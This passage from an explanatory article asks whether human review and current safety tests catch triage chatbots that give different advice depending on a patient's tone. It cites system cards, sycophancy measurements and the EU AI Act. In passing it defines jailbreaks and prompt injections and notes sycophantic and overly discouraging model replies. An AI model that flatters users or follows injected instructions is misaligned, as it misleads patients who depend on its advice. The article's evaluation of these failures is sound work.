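Human reviewers can add knowledge that a model lacks, especially if they can examine or phone the patient. However, the triage experiments do not measure how well reviewers correct a model's advice. Gourabathina and colleagues compared physicians with models but did not test them working together. Reviewers could also react to the patient's tone or accept the model's recommendation too readily. As a precaution, they could judge the case before seeing the model's advice.

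Review also takes time. In the veterans' health system that Hogan and colleagues studied, policy allowed staff three business days to answer a message. A quarter of the staff's messages seemed hurried, and only 3.3% asked the patient about symptoms. A three-day wait may be acceptable for a refill, but a person with chest pain needs advice immediately. A chatbot should recommend emergency care first, without waiting for a reviewer's approval.

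### What developers and regulators test

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. These tests cover related problems, but a model could pass them and still give different advice when a user's tone changes.

The robustness section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to redirect the model. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in one internal test. The health section reports scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, and on simulated long conversations about mental health. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinical work, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Neither section compares calm and frightened versions of the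 same case.

Such a comparison is needed because a model could score higher overall than its predecessor and still give frightened users worse advice than it gives calm users.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes standard safety evaluations covering user wellbeing, bias, integrity and requests related to its usage policy. Its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has two more relevant measures. Anthropic reports that sycophancy improved markedly compared with Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, increased slightly. Sycophancy could harm an embarrassed patient, and "wet blanket" responses could harm an anxious one. But counting such replies doesn't show whether two patients with the same symptoms would get the same recommendation.

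Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. The evaluation would detect the effects of tone only if it included versions of each case that differed only in tone. The requirement might also not cover general chatbots, even though people ask them about symptoms, because US and EU law define a medical device largely by its intended purpose.

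Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. The Act lists emergency patient triage and creditworthiness assessment as high-risk uses. Advice that changes with a patient's tone could reasonably count as an inconsistency, but Article 15 does not specify a test that presents the same facts in different wordings. A general chatbot also does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it about chest pain.
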